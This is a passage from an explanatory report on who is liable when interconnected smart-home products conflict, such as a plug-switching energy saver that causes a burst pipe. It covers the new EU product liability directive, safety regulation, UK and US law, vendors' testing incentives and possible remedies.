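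Peter E, who wrote the forum's guide to this problem, replied that the right clamp positions and app settings can prevent it wherever the charger is connected. But the installer has to know that particular combination in detail, and a charger installer may not know the battery. The owner also has to understand both apps, and a change to either can bring the problem back.

If Peter E is right, Indra is relying on knowledge that many installers don't have. Indra's page still explains that its chargers can't distinguish solar power from battery power, which buyers need to know. Whether a company can avoid paying for damage by publishing a disclaimer depends on the law.

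### Defects under the new European rules

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer has to compensate people for damage from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. The directive covers software, including AI systems and cloud services, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A company that sells a hub containing such software can still be liable for defects in the software.

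The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so many homes will contain products under both sets of rules for years. A software update that substantially modifies an older product may bring it under the new rules.

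A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The directive's introduction gives a smart home as an example.

This wording applies most directly to the affected product, which in the burst-pipe case is the thermostat. Its frost protection failed because another product cut the power. Another factor under the directive is whether a product meant to prevent damage fails to do so. The thermostat vendor could therefore be in a weaker position than the company whose software turned off the plug.

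The thermostat vendor would reply that no thermostat can run a heater without electricity. That is a good answer if the family claims the thermostat should have kept the pipe warm, but it is less convincing if they claim the thermostat should have warned them, since it measured the falling temperature all night.

The case against the energy-saving vendor rests on the general test of safety. A product that offers to switch off plugs in empty homes will foreseeably switch off some heaters in winter. Telling customers in the manual not to include heaters would help the vendor only a little, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the controller were a language-model agent that had chosen the plug itself, the vendor couldn't escape liability by calling the choice unexpected. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer that designs a product that can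 develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm.

The platform's responsibility depends partly on what its maker promised. A hub that passes on a valid command has probably done what people expect of it. If its maker advertises that it prevents conflicts between products, people are entitled to expect more, and a failure is more likely to count as a defect. This gives makers a reason not to offer coordination, even though their platforms often have the best information for it.

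Connecting two products doesn't automatically make each vendor responsible for the other's product. A manufacturer can be liable for another company's defective digital service, such as a voice assistant, if the manufacturer consented to the connection and its product needs the service for one of its functions. Making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as consent, so supporting Matter alone wouldn't make the thermostat vendor liable for the energy-saving controller. Presenting another company's service as part of the thermostat could count as consent.

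Vendors also have limited defences. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates it still controls. In most countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be difficult here, because Wilson and colleagues described the conflict between saving power and preventing frozen pipes in 2005. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it doesn't matter whether anyone at the company had read the paper.

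Electricians provide a service, so a claim against the installer would normally rest on the contract or on national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

### Which losses count

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. In the burst-pipe case, the family's losses might look like this:

| Loss | Amount | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and floor | €8,000 | Yes |
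| Laptop for both work and private use | €1,200 | Yes |
| Recovering family photos with no backup | €400 | Yes |
| Hotel during the repairs | €400 | Probably, as a result of the damage |
| Camera used only for work | €2,000 | No |
| The defective product itself | €150 | No |

The family could claim €10,000. If both vendors are liable, the family can collect the full amount from either one, which can then try to recover a share from the other. A judge may reduce the award if the family was also at fault, for instance by carelessly leaving the water on. A reduction of one fifth would leave the family with €8,000.

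Most of the conflicts in homes cause purely financial losses, which the directive doesn't cover. The loop between the heater and the window raises the electricity bill without damaging anything, and so does a battery that empties into a car. The owner may have a contract claim against the seller or installer, but few people would go to court over a few hundred euros when both products work.

### Proving which product was at fault

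The family has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a judge can order the company they are suing to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form the family can understand. If the company fails to disclose it, the judge must presume that the product was defective.

A judge must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The family wouldn't have to explain how an AI system works. The company can challenge all these presumptions.

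These rules work best against a single manufacturer. In the burst-pipe case, the thermostat's log shows a call for heat at 02:10 and nothing about the plug. If the family sues only the thermostat vendor, the disclosure rule covers only the evidence that vendor holds. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the family may also have to sue the energy-saving vendor before they know whether its product was involved. They have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

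A manufacturer that is liable to an injured person under the directive can't exclude or limit that liability in its contract terms, and neither can a smart-home platform that counts as a manufacturer. A disclaimer like Indra's could still influence what buyers expect from a charger.

### National laws are not all ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must adopt by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed progress less than four months before the deadline. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

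Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An Austrian ministry had published a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Where a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a family generally can't sue a company on the basis of the directive alone.

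The directive forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient except on certain points, so the national laws should be nearly identical, but some differences are appearing. Reed Smith reports that proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language about when proof is excessively difficult, which could help claimants. Finland also plans to keep excluding the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

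No court has yet applied the new rules to a conflict between household products. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that, under the German law, judges still have to work out when a software error entitles someone to compensation. A case in which neither product has an obvious error will be even harder to decide.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

Liability law deals with damage that has already happened, while safety law is meant to keep dangerous products off the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, requires companies to sell only safe products. Its most relevant provision here, reproduced in Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment*, requires anyone assessing a product to consider its effect on other products if people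 will foreseeably use them together, including when the products are interconnected.

The liability directive's list emphasises how other products affect the one under examination. The safety regulation fills the gap by requiring the energy-saving vendor to consider how its controller affects a heater.

The duty is limited to people's health and safety, so a flooded kitchen matters less than a resident who gets an electric shock from the wet wiring. EU-OSHA's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* explains that the regulation mainly fills gaps left by more specific product laws. For example, a connected thermostat already falls under EU rules for radio equipment, so the general duty applies only to risks that those rules leave out. A vendor can also consider foreseeable combinations without testing its product with any particular competitor's.

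Three newer EU laws add little about conflicts directly:

- **The AI Act** requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from their interaction with other systems. An ordinary home heating controller is unlikely to count as high-risk.
- **The Cyber Resilience Act** requires connected products to limit their negative impact on the availability of services from other devices. This is the closest of the three to a duty about conflicts, but it is part of a law on cybersecurity, and its main requirements start only in December 2027.
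- **The Data Act** gives users a right to data that their connected products generate. It doesn't prevent conflicts, but it could help a family find out who turned off the plug.

British policy on energy-smart appliances has concentrated on cybersecurity, data privacy, grid stability and whether appliances can work with different load controllers. For example, the 2021 smart charge point regulations require car chargers to delay scheduled starts by a random time, up to ten minutes by default, so that thousands of cars don't start charging at once. This protects the grid, but the car, battery and heat pump in one house can still overload the main fuse a few minutes later.

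In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs liability for defective products, and it is unclear whether software alone counts as a product under the Act. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new European rules by the same deadline as EU countries, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. The same burst pipe could therefore lead to different legal outcomes in Belfast and Liverpool.

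In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a family claiming that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An alert for a room that won't warm up is a strong candidate for such an alternative because it would cost little to add. A company that supplies a non-defective component is generally not liable for how someone else combines it with other products, unless it took a substantial part in combining them. That would help a vendor whose product only shares a hub with another. American claimants have the advantage that they can usually demand evidence from companies they aren't suing.

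### Why vendors test too little

A vendor that tests its product with a competitor's pays for the whole test but shares the benefits with the competitor, the customers and their insurers. Suppose a €100,000 test would prevent €400,000 of burst-pipe damage, 40% of which would otherwise lead to successful claims against the two vendors. If they would have split the €160,000 in claims equally, the test saves each of them €80,000. Neither has a financial reason to pay for the test alone, even though it would prevent damage worth four times its cost.

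If the vendors share the test, each pays €50,000 to save €80,000. Stricter liability can also encourage testing. If easier proof raised the share of successful claims from 40% to 60%, each vendor would face €120,000 in claims and have a reason to test even alone, though each might still wait for the other to do it.

The figures are invented, but the problem is general. It is worse for conflicts that only waste electricity, because these lead to almost no claims, so preventing them saves the vendor almost nothing beyond the cost of some support calls and returned products.

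A company that sells many kinds of household products has another reason not to fix conflicts, even when it could. It may profit from them, because every unresolved conflict with a competitor's product makes a single-brand home more attractive. Indra, for example, tells customers that a charger can communicate directly with a battery only if both are from the same brand. This may be technically sound, as may myenergi's advice to buy its own battery, but it also gives customers a reason to buy both products from one company.

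Platforms have mixed incentives. They need other companies' devices to work properly, so several support joint testing. But a platform that also sells its own thermostats and cameras gains less from resolving a conflict between two competitors' products.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the burst pipe | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Warns other homes after the first case | Privacy and fear of claims |
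| A named coordinator | Could keep the heater powered | Cost and dependence on one company |
| Published physical effects | Lets a program or installer spot the risk | Work to keep the lists accurate |
| Joint certification | Finds the conflict if testers try that combination | Cost and slower releases |
| Logs for residents | Show what turned off the plug | Reveal when the house is empty |

Shared incident reports would let vendors learn from problems that other vendors' customers have had. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) already requires manufacturers to report serious accidents, and the European Commission's *What is new in the GPSR for harmonised products?* confirms that the duty also applies to products covered by more specific laws, if those laws have no equivalent rule. The duty covers only deaths and harm to health, so manufacturers don't have to report a burst pipe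 that injured no one. Vendors may also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them.

Home insurers are in a better position to start such a system. They pay for burst pipes whichever product was involved, and under the new directive an insurer that has paid a family can take over the family's claim against a manufacturer. An insurer with fifty similar claims could notice that the same two products appear in most of them. To protect privacy, the shared reports could list only the products, software versions, settings and sequence of events.

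With **a named coordinator**, one company would decide whether the heater may lose power. This could have prevented the damage if someone had told the company what the heater was for. Naming the company in a contract would also help the family know whom to call. An installer or energy supplier could do this instead of the platform for a monthly fee. Either would probably want a cap on its liability, but a contract can't cap its liability to an injured person if it counts as the manufacturer.

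Published lists of products' physical effects probably offer the most benefit for the effort. The energy-saving vendor could state that its product cuts power to everything behind a plug, and the thermostat vendor could state that frost protection needs a permanent supply. Writing those two sentences takes a few minutes, and a program or a careful electrician could spot the conflict between them. However, vendors have to keep the lists up to date, and a list can't include where a pipe runs in a particular house.

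Joint certification addresses the incentive problem by spreading the cost of testing. It suits common product combinations that are dangerous when they fail, such as heating and anything that can switch it off. Requiring it for every lamp would be wasteful and could drive out small vendors, who can't afford as many tests as large ones.

**Logs that residents can obtain** make the other remedies work better, although they don't prevent the first burst pipe. With them, a family can find out which command cut the power and decide which company to sue, and an incident report can draw on recorded evidence. The Data Act provides a legal basis for access in the EU, but someone still has to combine files from three companies and correct for differences between their clocks. A useful log would record the time, the device, the command and the company that sent it. Because that information also reveals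 when people sleep and travel, the log should stay in the home unless the resident decides to share it, and old entries should be deleted after a set period. A few months would cover a pipe that froze in January and a leak discovered in March.

The most serious objection to joint certification is that it would slow product releases. If every update had to pass a test with several competitors' products, a vendor might need weeks to close a security hole, and a manufacturer can be liable for damage that results from a missing security update. A reasonable compromise would be to let vendors release security fixes immediately and require a joint test only for updates that change when a product may switch off heating, unlock a door or draw more power.
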